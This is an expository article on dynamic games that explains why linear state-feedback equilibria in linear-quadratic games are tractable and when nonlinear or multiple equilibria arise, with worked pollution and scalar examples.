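# Linear State-Feedback Strategies in Dynamic Games: Why They Are Tractable and What Is Lost by Ignoring Nonlinear Equilibria

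## Dynamic games, strategies and feedback equilibrium

A dynamic game is a mathematical model of several decision makers, called players, whose actions over time change a situation they share. The state is a variable that summarizes this situation, and each player has a cost or payoff that depends on how the state develops. Economists use dynamic games to study pollution, resource extraction and price competition, and control engineers apply them to robots, automated driving and electricity markets. A dynamic game in continuous time is usually called a differential game. *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications* (De Zeeuw, 2024) describes the subject as a combination of optimal control theory, which deals with one decision maker over time, and game theory, which deals with several.

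Much of the literature considers only linear strategies, in which a player's action is a fixed multiple of the state, with a constant added in some models. When the state moves linearly and the costs are quadratic, this reduces the hard problem of finding unknown functions to solving a set of matrix equations. But the same games can have other equilibria (combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). In a model of climate policy, Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, found nonlinear equilibria that leave every country better off than the linear one. How much is lost by considering only linear strategies therefore depends on what the neglected equilibria look like.

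### Two countries and one stock

A plain case comes from Dockner and Van Long (1991), in *International Pollution Control*. Two countries produce goods, production causes emissions, and the emissions of both add to a single stock of pollution. Write $x(t)$ for the stock at time $t$ and $u_i(t)$ for the emissions of country $i$. The stock obeys

$$\dot x(t) = u_1(t) + u_2(t) - \delta x(t), \qquad x(0) = x_0,$$

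where $\dot x$ is the rate of change and $\delta$ the fraction that nature removes per unit of time. This equation is the dynamics of the game. Country $i$ wants to make

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\left[\beta u_i(t) - \tfrac12 u_i(t)^2 - \tfrac12 \gamma x(t)^2\right]dt$$

as large as possible. The first two terms are the benefit of producing, which grows with emissions up to $u_i = \beta$ and shrinks beyond that point; the third is the damage from the stock. The factor $e^{-rt}$ is discounting: at a discount rate $r$ above zero, a given damage weighs less the later it comes. The horizon, the stretch of time over which the players count costs and benefits, is infinite here. In a game with a finite horizon the sum stops at a last date $T$, usually with a terminal cost on the state that the players leave behind.

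The stock $x$ is called the state because, given its current level, nothing else about the past affects the future. Two histories that lead to the same $x$ therefore leave the countries with the same problem from then on. Each country affects the other only through this stock.

A Nash equilibrium of this game is a pair of strategies such that neither country can raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy. (Where players minimise costs instead of maximising payoffs, only the sign changes.) The definition does not specify what counts as a strategy, and in a dynamic game the outcome depends on that choice.

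### What a player may condition on

An open-loop strategy fixes a player's action for every date in advance, based only on the initial state. A state-feedback strategy, which economists call a Markov strategy, is a function $\phi_i(x)$ that gives the player's action for the currently observed state; with a finite horizon, it may also depend on the date. A memory strategy can use past states as well as the present one, so a player can respond to how the state came about. Control engineers call this information structure closed-loop.

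With a single decision maker and no randomness, the best schedule and the best rule give the same result, because following the best rule from the initial state produces the best schedule. Starr and Ho (1968), in *On Some Further Properties of Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, showed that this equivalence fails when several players have different objectives. If my rivals follow rules that depend on the state, my action affects theirs by changing the state, and I have to take that into account. There is no such effect if they follow schedules.

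The pollution game shows how much can turn on this. Take $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.25$, $\delta = 0.4$ and $r = 0.2$, values chosen only for illustration. If the countries maximise their joint payoff, the formulas in de Zeeuw put the steady state, the stock at which emissions and natural removal balance, at about 0.97. In the open-loop equilibrium it is 1.62. In the equilibrium in linear state-feedback strategies it is 1.90, and each country follows the rule

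$$u_i = 0.697 - 0.167\,x.$$

Both countries emit less when the stock is higher. Each therefore knows that if it emits an extra unit, the other will observe a larger stock and cut back, which offsets part of the damage. This weakens each country's incentive to limit its own emissions, so the stock ends up higher than under fixed schedules. The harm comes from the downward slope of the rule, and a rule with another shape would create different incentives.

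### Equilibrium from every state

A state-feedback strategy also prescribes actions in states that the players never expect to reach. An equilibrium that holds only from the initial state barely constrains those actions, which allows some odd solutions. A small game in the same paper by Starr and Ho illustrates the problem. Two players each choose action 0 or 1 in each of two stages. Their first choices lead to one of three states, and each state has its own table of costs for the second choice. Working backwards, one finds the second-stage equilibrium in every state and adds its costs to those of the first stage. The sums are as follows, with player 1's cost first and the states numbered as in de Zeeuw.

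| First actions | Costs at once | Next state | Equilibrium costs there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 5 |
| 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 1 | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 2 | 0, 3 | 5, 3 |

The only pair of first actions from which neither player wants to switch alone is (0, 1), which gives each a cost of 4. Both would prefer (1, 0), with costs 3 and 2, but player 1 could then lower its cost to 2 by switching to action 0.

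The better outcome is an equilibrium in open-loop strategies. Player 1 commits to action 1 at both stages and player 2 to action 0 at both. If player 1 switches its first action, the game goes to state 2 as before, but player 2 still plays action 0 there. Player 1's second-stage cost is then 2 instead of 0, which brings its total cost to 4, so it does not benefit from switching.

Players who observe the state can imitate this commitment by using rules that ignore it. Player 2 adopts the rule "action 0 in every state". The imitation is an equilibrium in state-dependent rules when judged only from the initial state. But in state 2, action 1 gives player 2 a lower cost than action 0 whatever player 1 does, so player 2 would not follow the rule if the game arrived there. Starr and Ho wrote that only one pair of state-dependent rules had the Nash property. De Zeeuw tabulates all eight rules of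 each player and finds three such pairs, including the imitated commitment. Only the backward solution remains an equilibrium in every state.

The standard requirement is therefore a feedback equilibrium, a profile of state-feedback strategies (one for each player) in which every strategy is a best response to the others from every state, not just the initial one. Economists call it a Markov-perfect equilibrium. It excludes threats and promises that a player would not carry out when the time came, and the strategies remain an equilibrium if an accident or a mistake pushes the state off its expected path. This credibility can leave players worse off, as it does both players in the two-stage game. The open-loop solution remains relevant where players can bind themselves or where observing the state is expensive.

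### The linear-quadratic game and the Bellman equation

A linear-quadratic (LQ) game is a dynamic game whose state moves linearly in state and actions and whose costs are quadratic. The pollution game is one, in continuous time. For discrete time, Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games*, write the dynamics with $N$ players as

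$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + \sum_{i=1}^N B^i u^i_t + w_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector of $n$ numbers, $u^i_t$ is player $i$'s action, the matrix $A$ describes how the state would move by itself, $B^i$ how player $i$ pushes it, and $w_t$ is random noise with mean zero. In each period player $i$ bears the cost

$$c^i(x_t,u^i_t) = x_t^\top Q^i x_t + (u^i_t)^\top R^i u^i_t ,$$

a penalty on states away from zero plus a penalty on the player's own effort. With a finite horizon, player $i$ minimises the expected average

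$$J^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c^i(x_t,u^i_t) + x_T^\top Q^i_T x_T\right)\right],$$

and with an infinite horizon the limit of the average cost as $T$ grows. A linear strategy in this game has the form $u^i_t = K^i_t x_t$, where the matrix $K^i_t$ is the gain. Other versions of the LQ game add terms that are linear in the state or the actions, as the benefit $\beta u_i$ is in the pollution game, and the strategies then acquire a constant.

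Over an infinite horizon, Salizzoni and colleagues also require that the equilibrium strategies keep the system stable, so that without noise the state would return to zero. Under discounting, finite costs do not guarantee this. *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria* (Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon, 2026) shows that discounted LQ games can have equilibria with finite costs in which the state does not settle. For example, if the state grows by 5% a period, its square grows by about 10%, and a discount factor of 0.9 per period is just enough to keep the discounted sum of squares finite.

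To find a feedback equilibrium one needs to know what each state is worth. Player $i$'s value function $V^i_t(x)$ is the total cost that player $i$ will bear from date $t$ on if the state is $x$ and everyone plays the given strategies. (The factor $1/T$ does not affect any choice and drops out.) At the last date it is the terminal cost, $V^i_T(x) = x^\top Q^i_T x$. At earlier dates, if the others use the rules $\phi^j_t$ and player $i$ responds optimally, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

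$$V^i_t(x) = \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,c^i(x,u) + V^i_{t+1}\Big(Ax + B^i u + \sum_{j\neq i} B^j \phi^j_t(x) + w_t\Big)\right].$$

The equation breaks a long problem into single steps. At each step, the player weighs the immediate cost of an action against the value of the state it leads to. That value, given by $V^i_{t+1}$, already accounts for everything that happens afterwards. Because the calculation runs backwards and covers every $x$ at every date, its solutions hold from every state, as a feedback equilibrium requires.

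Compared with ordinary control there is one complication. The others' rules appear inside the next state, and those rules solve Bellman equations of their own, in which player $i$'s rule appears. Janani S K, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games*, accordingly describe the computation as a sequence of nested equilibrium problems, one at each time step. In continuous time the Bellman equation becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation. For country 1 in the pollution game, facing a rule $\phi_2$, it reads

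$$rV_1(x) = \max_{u}\left[\beta u - \tfrac12u^2 - \tfrac12\gamma x^2 + V_1'(x)\big(u + \phi_2(x) - \delta x\big)\right].$$

The derivative $V_1'(x)$ is the value to country 1 of one more unit of stock, which is negative when pollution is harmful. $V_1'(x)$ is multiplied by the rate at which the stock changes.

In general, the unknowns in these equations are functions, which a finite list of numbers may not be able to describe. But when players use linear strategies in an LQ game, the value functions are quadratic, and their coefficients solve a set of matrix equations called the coupled Riccati equations.

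### Restricting the candidates or restricting the deviations

"Equilibrium in linear strategies" can mean two things. The first definition restricts candidate equilibria to linear strategies but tests each one against every deviation open to a player, linear or not. *Optimal Modified Feedback Strategies in LQ Games under Control Imperfections* (2025) uses this definition, requiring each player's control to minimise that player's cost against the opponent's linear feedback. The second definition restricts the deviations too. In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026), a strategy consists of a gain and a constant, and a profile is an equilibrium if no player can do better with another gain and constant from the permitted set.

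The latter test is easier to pass, and outside the pure LQ setting the difference can matter. Suppose that emissions in the pollution game cannot be negative. The linear rule above gives negative emissions once the stock exceeds about 4.2, so a country needs a kinked rule that stays at zero above that level. Comparing only linear rules would never find it.

In an LQ game without such constraints, the two tests agree under standard conditions, provided that the permitted set contains the best linear reply. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) states that, in one version of the game, a player's optimal control is unique and linear when all the other players use their linear equilibrium strategies. At a linear equilibrium, therefore, no player can do better by switching alone to a nonlinear strategy.

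The agreement between the tests does not justify restricting the candidates to linear profiles. If one player adopts a nonlinear rule, the other no longer faces an LQ problem, and its best response is generally nonlinear too. Two nonlinear rules may be best responses to each other. Testing a linear profile cannot reveal such a pair, because each test changes only one player's rule and leaves the other's linear.

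The focus on linear strategies goes back to *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (Starr and Ho, 1969), which assumed value functions quadratic in the state, obtained matrix differential equations, and called the LQ game "analytically tractable". Başar (2026) recalls in *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory* that three publications in 1971 went further and claimed that such games have only linear equilibria. Başar published a counterexample with memory strategies in 1974.

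Nobody now defends that claim in general, but researchers still restrict themselves to linear strategies for a practical reason. Salizzoni and colleagues do so because solving the coupled Riccati equations gives the equilibria. They add that nonlinear equilibria might exist, but that "no general method is known for computing them in the LQ setting". This leaves open how many equilibria the linear restriction misses and whether the players would be better off in them.

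## Why linear strategies are best responses to linear strategies

A finite-horizon LQ game in discrete time has exactly one feedback equilibrium among all state-feedback strategies, and that equilibrium is linear, if a certain system of linear equations has exactly one solution at every date. In that case, considering only linear strategies misses no feedback equilibria. The proof builds on the fact that the best response to linear strategies is itself linear, a property that holds much more widely than the uniqueness result.

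### One player against linear opponents

Suppose that every player except $i$ uses a linear strategy $u^j_t = K^j_t x_t$. Substituting these rules into the dynamics gives

$$x_{t+1} = \tilde A_t x_t + B^i u^i_t + w_t, \qquad \tilde A_t = A + \sum_{j\neq i} B^j K^j_t .$$

The opponents now appear only in the matrix $\tilde A_t$. Player $i$ has a problem with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and one decision maker, which control engineers call the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). To solve it, work backwards and suppose that the value function at the next date is quadratic, $V^i_{t+1}(x) = x^\top P x$ plus a constant, as the terminal cost is. Leaving out the indices, player $i$ chooses $u$ to minimise

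$$u^\top R u + (\tilde A x + B u)^\top P\, (\tilde A x + B u).$$

The noise adds only a constant, because its mean is zero. Completing the square turns the expression into

$$(u-\hat K x)^\top (R + B^\top P B)(u-\hat K x) \;+\; x^\top\!\left(\tilde A^\top P \tilde A - \tilde A^\top P B\,(R+B^\top P B)^{-1}B^\top P\tilde A\right)x,$$

$$\hat K = -(R+B^\top P B)^{-1}B^\top P \tilde A .$$

Only the first term depends on the action. If $R$ is positive definite and $P$ is positive semidefinite, that term is zero at $u = \hat K x$ and positive everywhere else, so the best action is a fixed matrix times the state. The second term is quadratic in $x$, and adding the current cost $x^\top Q x$ gives a value function at date $t$ that is also quadratic. The same argument then applies at date $t-1$.

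The calculation did not assume that player $i$ uses a linear rule. Adding a nonlinear part to the rule, so that $u = \hat K x + d(x)$, raises player $i$'s loss by $d(x)^\top (R+B^\top P B)\, d(x)$ in every state where $d(x)$ is not zero. Summed over all dates and averaged over the noise, these increases are exactly the amount by which the strategy's expected loss exceeds the minimum. This holds whether $d$ depends on the present state, on past states or on a coin toss. Therefore, no player can gain by deviating alone from a linear equilibrium, even to a nonlinear strategy.

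The argument still holds with some additions to the model. Hungerländer (2008), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, gave each player target values for the states and actions and added a constant drift to the dynamics. The equilibrium strategies are then affine, meaning that each is a gain times the state plus a constant. The targets and the drift enter only the equations for the constants, so they shift a player's rule without changing its slope. Similarly, in the pollution game, a larger benefit $\beta$ raises the constant, 0.697, but leaves the slope at −0.167. In *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, the noise grows with the state and the actions, but its variance is quadratic in them, so it only adds another quadratic term to the expression the player minimises.

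Over an infinite horizon, a player whose opponents use constant gains again faces an LQR problem, but the solution now requires that the player can stabilise the system given those gains and that any instability raises the player's own cost. Salizzoni and colleagues guarantee the second condition by assuming that every $Q^i$ is positive definite. Without such an assumption, a single player's Riccati equation may have several solutions, and the one with the lowest cost may leave the state unstable.

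The linear class is closed under best replies, but it need not attract strategies from outside. *On the Stability of the Best Reply Maps for Noncooperative Differential Games* (2017) examines what happens when two players repeatedly replace their strategies with best replies to each other. For a class of LQ games, this iteration returns to the equilibrium from nearby affine strategies, but an example in the paper shows that it can fail to return after a small nonlinear disturbance.

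### The coupled Riccati equations

In an equilibrium, every player's gain must be a best reply to the others at the same date. Multiplying the formula for $\hat K$ by $R+B^\top P B$ and writing out $\tilde A$ gives one linear equation per player. For two players they are

$$\begin{bmatrix} R^1+B^{1\top}P^1_{t+1}B^1 & B^{1\top}P^1_{t+1}B^2\\[2pt] B^{2\top}P^2_{t+1}B^1 & R^2+B^{2\top}P^2_{t+1}B^2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}K^1_t\\[2pt] K^2_t\end{bmatrix} = -\begin{bmatrix}B^{1\top}P^1_{t+1}A\\[2pt] B^{2\top}P^2_{t+1}A\end{bmatrix},$$

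and with more players the system has more rows of the same kind. Call the large matrix on the left $M_t$. Once the gains are available, the value functions one date earlier follow from

$$P^i_t = Q^i + K^{i\top}_t R^i K^i_t + \Big(A+\sum_j B^jK^j_t\Big)^{\!\top} P^i_{t+1}\Big(A+\sum_j B^jK^j_t\Big), \qquad P^i_T = Q^i_T .$$

These are the coupled Riccati equations for a finite horizon. The matrices $P^i_{t+1}$ give the gains $K^i_t, $ the gains give $P^i_t$, and so on back to the first date, so the computation needs no starting guess. With three players, two actions each and twelve state variables, each date requires solving a system with a six-by-six matrix and twelve right-hand sides.

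### Uniqueness among all state-feedback strategies

Closure alone leaves room for a pair of nonlinear rules that are best replies to each other. The last stage removes that room. Take any feedback equilibrium $\phi$, with no assumption about the shape of its rules. At date $T$ player $i$ pays $x^\top Q^i_T x$, whatever the players did before. At date $T-1$, in a given state $x$, the players therefore face a one-shot game in which player $i$ minimises

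$$u^{i\top}R^iu^i + \Big(Ax+\sum_jB^ju^j\Big)^{\!\top} Q^i_T\Big(Ax+\sum_jB^ju^j\Big).$$

Because $\phi$ is an equilibrium from every state, the actions $\phi^1_{T-1}(x),\dots,\phi^N_{T-1}(x)$ must be a Nash equilibrium of this one-shot game. Each player's cost is strictly convex in its own action, so an action is a best reply exactly when the derivative is zero:

$$R^iu^i + B^{i\top}Q^i_T\Big(Ax+\sum_jB^ju^j\Big)=0 .$$

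Together these conditions form a system of linear equations for the actions, with matrix $M_{T-1}$ and a right-hand side equal to a matrix times $x$. If $M_{T-1}$ is invertible, the system has one solution, which is linear in $x$ even though the argument solves for the actions at each state separately and does not compare strategies as functions. The resulting value functions are quadratic, so the players face the same kind of problem at date $T-2$ as at $T-1$, and the induction continues to the first date.

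The induction derives the quadratic form of the value function, which Starr and Ho had assumed. Hungerländer worked it out in full, formalizing a heuristic argument in the standard textbook by Başar and Olsder. In the thesis, the linearity of the actions is inferred from the linearity of the right-hand side of the stage equations. That inference is sound only because the theorem also requires these equations to have a unique solution. *On finite-horizon approximation of an infinite-horizon feedback Nash equilibrium* (2025) states the same condition, an invertible matrix at each step, for games whose value functions also contain linear terms and constants.

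The conclusion also covers strategies with memory, provided that the equilibrium must hold after every history. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, allow each action to depend on all past states. They suppose that a second equilibrium exists and consider the last date on which it differs from the linear one. The two equilibria agree after that date, so their continuation values are the same quadratic functions. The players' actions at that date must then solve the same linear equations and be the same in both equilibria, which contradicts the supposition that they differ. The theorem concerns a variant of the game in which each player guards against an imaginary adversary, who incurs a penalty for distorting the other players' actions. As the penalty rises without limit, the variant becomes the ordinary game, and the step about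 the last differing date also works there. However, if an equilibrium need only hold from the initial state, memory strategies can produce many more equilibria.

### When the stage equations fail

Salizzoni and colleagues put the result as an equivalence: the finite-horizon game has a unique feedback equilibrium if and only if the stage equations have a unique solution at every date. They add that no known conditions on the matrices of the game guarantee this in general. In a game with a one-dimensional state the problem does not arise. For two players with one action each, the determinant of $M_t$ is

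$$R^1R^2 + R^2(B^1)^2P^1_{t+1} + R^1(B^2)^2P^2_{t+1},$$

which is always positive. With more state variables the determinant can vanish, and a small example shows what then goes wrong. Let the state have two components, let one decision remain, and let the next state be

$$y_1 = x_1+u_1, \qquad y_2 = x_1+u_2 .$$

Player 1 pays $u_1^2+(y_1+2y_2)^2+y_2^2$ and player 2 pays $u_2^2+(2y_1+y_2)^2+y_1^2$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the same equation twice:

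$$u_1+u_2=-\tfrac32x_1 .$$

Each player's best reply is to bring the sum of the actions to this level, and nothing determines how they divide the effort. Player 1 can use any function $h(x)$, say $h(x)=x_1^2$, if player 2 uses the rule $-\tfrac32x_1-h(x)$. When $h$ is nonlinear, these strategies form a nonlinear feedback equilibrium of a single-stage LQ game. The equilibria differ in cost. If the players share the effort equally, each has a cost of about $1.19\,x_1^2$. If player 1 contributes only $-x_1/6$, its cost is $0.17\,x_1^2$ and player 2's is $4.25\,x_1^2$.

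Such cases depend on an exact coincidence among the numbers, and almost any small change to the costs restores uniqueness. Velasevic and colleagues give a sufficient condition for their robust game that one can check player by player. Since the condition involves $P^i_{t+1}$, one has to check it during the recursion. In practice, a program can test the matrix at each date before solving the system.

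### A scalar game worked backwards

Consider two players and one state variable with

$$x_{t+1}=3x_t+u_1+u_2 .$$

Player $i$ incurs a loss of $x^2+u_i^2$ in each period, and both players incur a final loss of $x^2$. If neither player acts, the state $x$ triples every period. Both want it near zero, but each would prefer that the other apply the control needed to keep it there.

With one decision left, player $i$ minimises $u_i^2+(3x+u_1+u_2)^2$. The two first-order conditions are $u_i+3x+u_1+u_2=0$, and their only solution is $u_1=u_2=-x$. To see that no nonlinear rule does better, suppose that player 2 plays $-x$. Player 1 then pays

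$$u_1^2+(2x+u_1)^2 = 2(u_1+x)^2+2x^2,$$

apart from the current $x^2$, and any departure from $-x$ increases the first term. Each player's value with one decision left is $3x^2$.

In general, if the value at the next date is $Px^2$ for both players, the equations give

$$K=-\frac{3P}{1+2P},\qquad x_{t+1}=\frac{3}{1+2P}\,x_t,\qquad P_{\text{new}}=1+K^2+P\left(\frac{3}{1+2P}\right)^{2}.$$

| Decisions left | $P$ at the next date | Gain of each player | Next state | $P$ now |
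|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.000 $x$ | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | −1.286 | 0.429 $x$ | 3.204 |
| 3 | 3.204 | −1.298 | 0.405 $x$ | 3.209 |
| 4 | 3.209 | −1.298 | 0.404 $x$ | 3.209 |

The players exert less effort at the last stage because only one period's cost lies ahead. Two stages earlier the gain has almost settled.

In equilibrium, each player incurs a cost of $3.209\,x^2$, about 4% more than the $3.080\,x^2$ each would incur if the two minimised their joint cost over three decisions. Over this horizon, there is no other state-feedback equilibrium that would reduce this gap.

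### Costs that are not quadratic

Replace the terminal cost $x^2$ in this game with $x^4$ and keep everything else. With one decision left, the first-order condition is $u_i=-2y^3$, where $y$ is the next state. Since $y=3x+u_1+u_2$, the next state solves the cubic equation

$$y+4y^3=3x .$$

The equation has one solution for each $x$, so the one-stage equilibrium is still unique, but the ratio of action to state now varies. It is about −0.29 at $x=0.1$, −1.09 at $x=1$ and −1.40 at $x=10$. The players react proportionally less to small states, where the fourth power is negligible, than to large ones.

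One date earlier, the players' first-order conditions contain the derivative of the value function $x^2+4y^6+y^4$, where $y$ is the root of the cubic. This function is no longer a polynomial in $x$, and solving the conditions produces a still more complicated one. In the LQ game a few coefficients describe the value function at every date, but here its form changes at each step, so a computer has to store an approximation to the whole function. A player's future cost also now depends on the opponent's nonlinear reaction, so convexity is no longer certain and a stage may have several equilibria or none.

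The same loss appears in continuous time. *Syntheses of differential games and pseudo-Riccati equations* (2002) treats linear dynamics with a payoff that is not quadratic. Such a payoff generally lacks the needed convexity and concavity, and whether an equilibrium exists in explicit state-feedback form becomes a separate question. In *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, Bressan and Priuli (2005) proved that feedback equilibria exist in a class of discounted games with nonlinear costs, and gave counterexamples on uniqueness and stability.

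### Continuous time with a fixed end

A continuous-time game with a final date $T$ has known terminal costs but no last decision. If the horizon is divided into short periods, the backward argument gives a unique linear equilibrium for each period length at which the stage equations are solvable. As the periods shrink, these equilibria can approach the linear equilibrium of the continuous game, but that game may also have equilibria that no such sequence approaches. In continuous time, the players' HJB equations replace the one-shot games. These are partial differential equations coupled through the slopes of the value functions. With more than one state variable, such systems are usually ill-posed, meaning that tiny changes in the terminal cost can greatly change the solution. Standard uniqueness theorems are then of little help.

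The uniqueness results for continuous time therefore hold only within a restricted class of strategies. According to Engwerda's *The Solution Set of the n-Player Scalar Feedback Nash Algebraic Riccati Equations* (1999), Lukes proved in 1971 that the finite-horizon equilibrium is unique among affine strategies without memory. This rules out a second linear equilibrium but does not rule out nonlinear ones.

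Papavassilopoulos and Cruz (1979), in *On the uniqueness of Nash strategies*, showed uniqueness in a much larger class, where players may use any analytic function of the current state and time, but no other strategies, and the data of the game are also analytic. A function is analytic if it equals its power series near every point. The HJB equation suggests why this is enough. The terminal cost gives the value functions at $T$, the equation then gives their rate of change with time at $T$, and differentiating it repeatedly gives all higher derivatives. Together, these values and derivatives completely determine an analytic function.

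Linear dynamics and quadratic costs are analytic, so the theorem applies to LQ games. If the game ends at a fixed time, it can have no equilibrium in polynomials, sines or exponentials of the state other than the linear one. But economic models often produce strategies with kinks or jumps, for example where emissions reach zero, which the theorem does not cover. Başar and Olsder's textbook leaves open whether a finite-horizon LQ game in continuous time can have nonlinear equilibria when players may use less regular functions of the state.

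### No last stage

Backward induction needs a date at which the players' remaining costs no longer depend on anyone's strategy, and an infinite horizon has no such date. The same unknown value function appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, as the value of today's state and of tomorrow's. A quadratic value tomorrow still leads to linear actions today and hence to a quadratic value today, but nothing ensures that the value is quadratic in the first place. If the players expect each other to use certain nonlinear rules forever, the resulting value functions are generally not quadratic, and they may in turn make the same nonlinear rules optimal.

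A single decision maker does not have this problem, because its value function, the lowest cost attainable from each state, does not depend on anyone's expectations. In a game, a player's lowest attainable cost depends on the opponents' rules, which in turn depend on what the opponents expect. Several sets of expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, even among linear strategies. The scalar game above has exactly one feedback equilibrium when it lasts a million periods, but it has two additional linear equilibria when it lasts forever.

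*Uniqueness of Markov-Perfect Equilibrium in Infinite-Time Affine-Quadratic Differential-Games* (Lockwood, 1996) gives sufficient conditions for a continuous-time game with two players and one state variable to have a unique equilibrium in affine strategies. It also gives examples with several such equilibria. A Riccati solver can find only one equilibrium in a game that meets the conditions, but the game may also have non-affine equilibria, which the solver cannot represent.

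### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's loss is the other's gain, and a multiplicity of equilibria does no harm. Let $J(\phi_1,\phi_2)$ be the amount that player 1 pays to player 2, and suppose that $(\phi_1,\phi_2)$ and $(\psi_1,\psi_2)$ are both equilibria. Then

$$J(\phi_1,\phi_2)\le J(\psi_1,\phi_2)\le J(\psi_1,\psi_2)\le J(\phi_1,\psi_2)\le J(\phi_1,\phi_2).$$

The first and third inequalities hold because player 1 cannot lower the payment by deviating unilaterally from an equilibrium, and the second and fourth hold because player 2 cannot raise it that way. The chain begins and ends with the same payment, so all four payments are equal. This argument doesn't require the strategies to be linear or the game to have a last stage. Therefore, if a zero-sum LQ game has a linear equilibrium, any nonlinear equilibrium gives both players the same result, over a finite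 or an infinite horizon.

Here the closure argument needs an additional condition to ensure that the linear equilibrium exists. Player 2 benefits from a large state, so its problem has a solution only if the penalty on its effort is large enough. Suppose that one decision remains and player 2 maximises $(x+u_1+u_2)^2-m\,u_2^2$. If $m$ is above 1, its best action is linear in $x+u_1$, but if $m$ is below 1, it can raise this objective without limit. Velasevic and colleagues impose the corresponding condition on the adversaries in their robust game.

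In nonzero-sum games, the players' costs generally differ from one equilibrium to another. *Properties of Nash Solutions of a Two-Stage Nonzero-Sum Game* derives uncountably many affine Nash equilibria for a two-stage game with quadratic costs and dynamic information, where what the players know depends on earlier actions. These equilibria all have the same costs only if the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game or to a team problem, in which the players share one objective, and the pollution game is neither.

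## Several linear equilibria over an infinite horizon

A game over an infinite horizon can have several linear equilibria, up to $2^N-1$ if it has $N$ players and one state variable. With more than one state variable, researchers know neither a general bound on the number nor a method that reliably finds them all.

### The stationary equations

If the game never ends and its matrices do not change over time, the players can use the same gains at every date. The coupled Riccati equations of the finite-horizon game then lose their time indices. Write $A_c = A+\sum_j B^jK^j$ for the matrix that moves the state when everyone plays. The stationary equations are

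$$K^i=-(R^i+B^{i\top}P^iB^i)^{-1}B^{i\top}P^i\Big(A+\sum_{j\neq i}B^jK^j\Big),\qquad P^i=Q^i+K^{i\top}R^iK^i+A_c^\top P^iA_c .$$

The second equation is linear in $P^i$ when the gains are fixed, and the first equations are linear in the gains when the value matrices are fixed. When both are unknown, the equations form a polynomial system, which can have no solution, one or many. A solution is an equilibrium if it also keeps the state stable. Salizzoni and colleagues show that it always does when every $Q^i$ and $P^i$ is positive definite.

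With a single state variable the equations become simple enough to solve by hand. Let the state follow $x_{t+1}=ax_t+\sum_i u_{i,t}$ and let player $i$ minimise $\sum_t\gamma^t(\sigma_i x_t^2+u_{i,t}^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\sigma_i$ the weight on the state. If the players use gains $k_i$, the state is multiplied every period by $c=a+\sum_i k_i$, and player $i$'s cost is a geometric series:

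$$V_i(x)=\frac{\sigma_i+k_i^2}{1-\gamma c^2}\,x^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $k_i$ to zero gives the best-response condition

$$\gamma c\,k_i^2+(1-\gamma c^2)\,k_i+\gamma c\,\sigma_i=0 .$$

For a given $c$, this is a quadratic equation in player $i$'s own gain. Its two roots have product $\sigma_i$, and the second root makes several equilibria possible.

### Three equilibria in one game

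Take the scalar game from the finite-horizon calculation, $x_{t+1}=3x_t+u_1+u_2$, with unit weights and no discounting. Both players' gains must now solve the same quadratic,

$$c\,k^2+(1-c^2)\,k+c=0 .$$

Suppose that they use the same root. Then $c=3+2k$, and substitution gives $2k^3+9k^2+6k-3=0$. Of the three solutions only $k=-1.298$ keeps the state stable.

Suppose instead that the players use different roots. The sum of the roots is $c-1/c$, and by the definition of $c$ it is also $c-3$, so $c=1/3$. The two gains then have sum $-8/3$ and product 1, so they are −2.215 and −0.451, and either player can have either gain.

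| Gain of player 1 | Gain of player 2 | Next state | Cost of player 1 | Cost of player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.298 | −1.298 | 0.404 $x$ | 3.21 $x^2$ | 3.21 $x^2$ | 6.42 $x^2$ |
| −2.215 | −0.451 | 0.333 $x$ | 6.65 $x^2$ | 1.35 $x^2$ | 8.00 $x^2$ |
| −0.451 | −2.215 | 0.333 $x$ | 1.35 $x^2$ | 6.65 $x^2$ | 8.00 $x^2$ |

In the second row, player 1 supplies most of the control that stabilizes the state. Without player 2's control, the state would still shrink to 0.785 of its size each period, so player 2 has little reason to act. Player 1 cannot cut back, because player 2 does so little that the state would grow by a factor of 2.55 per period without player 1's control.

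None of the three equilibria Pareto-dominates another, since each lopsided one is the best of the three for one player and the worst for the other. Joint cost is again about 4% above its minimum in the symmetric equilibrium, but 30% above it in the lopsided ones. The three rules can also form parts of nonlinear equilibria, in which the players switch between them depending on the state.

### How many equilibria a scalar game has

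The lopsided equilibria exist only if the quadratic has two different real roots at $c=1/(\gamma a)$. In the symmetric game, where both players have the weight $\sigma$, this gives the condition

$$|a|>\sqrt{\sigma}+\sqrt{\sigma+\tfrac1\gamma}\,,$$

which Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026) prove in *On Two-Player Scalar Discrete-Time Linear Quadratic Games*. With unit weights and no discounting the threshold is 2.414. Below it the symmetric equilibrium is the only stable one in linear strategies. Multiplicity is thus a feature of games in which the state would grow fast if left alone, and the gap between the players widens with $a$. At $a=5$ the two costs in a lopsided equilibrium are 22.9 $x^2$ and 1.1 $x^2$. Discounting raises the threshold, though only slightly at ordinary rates (to 2.453 at $\gamma=0.9$).

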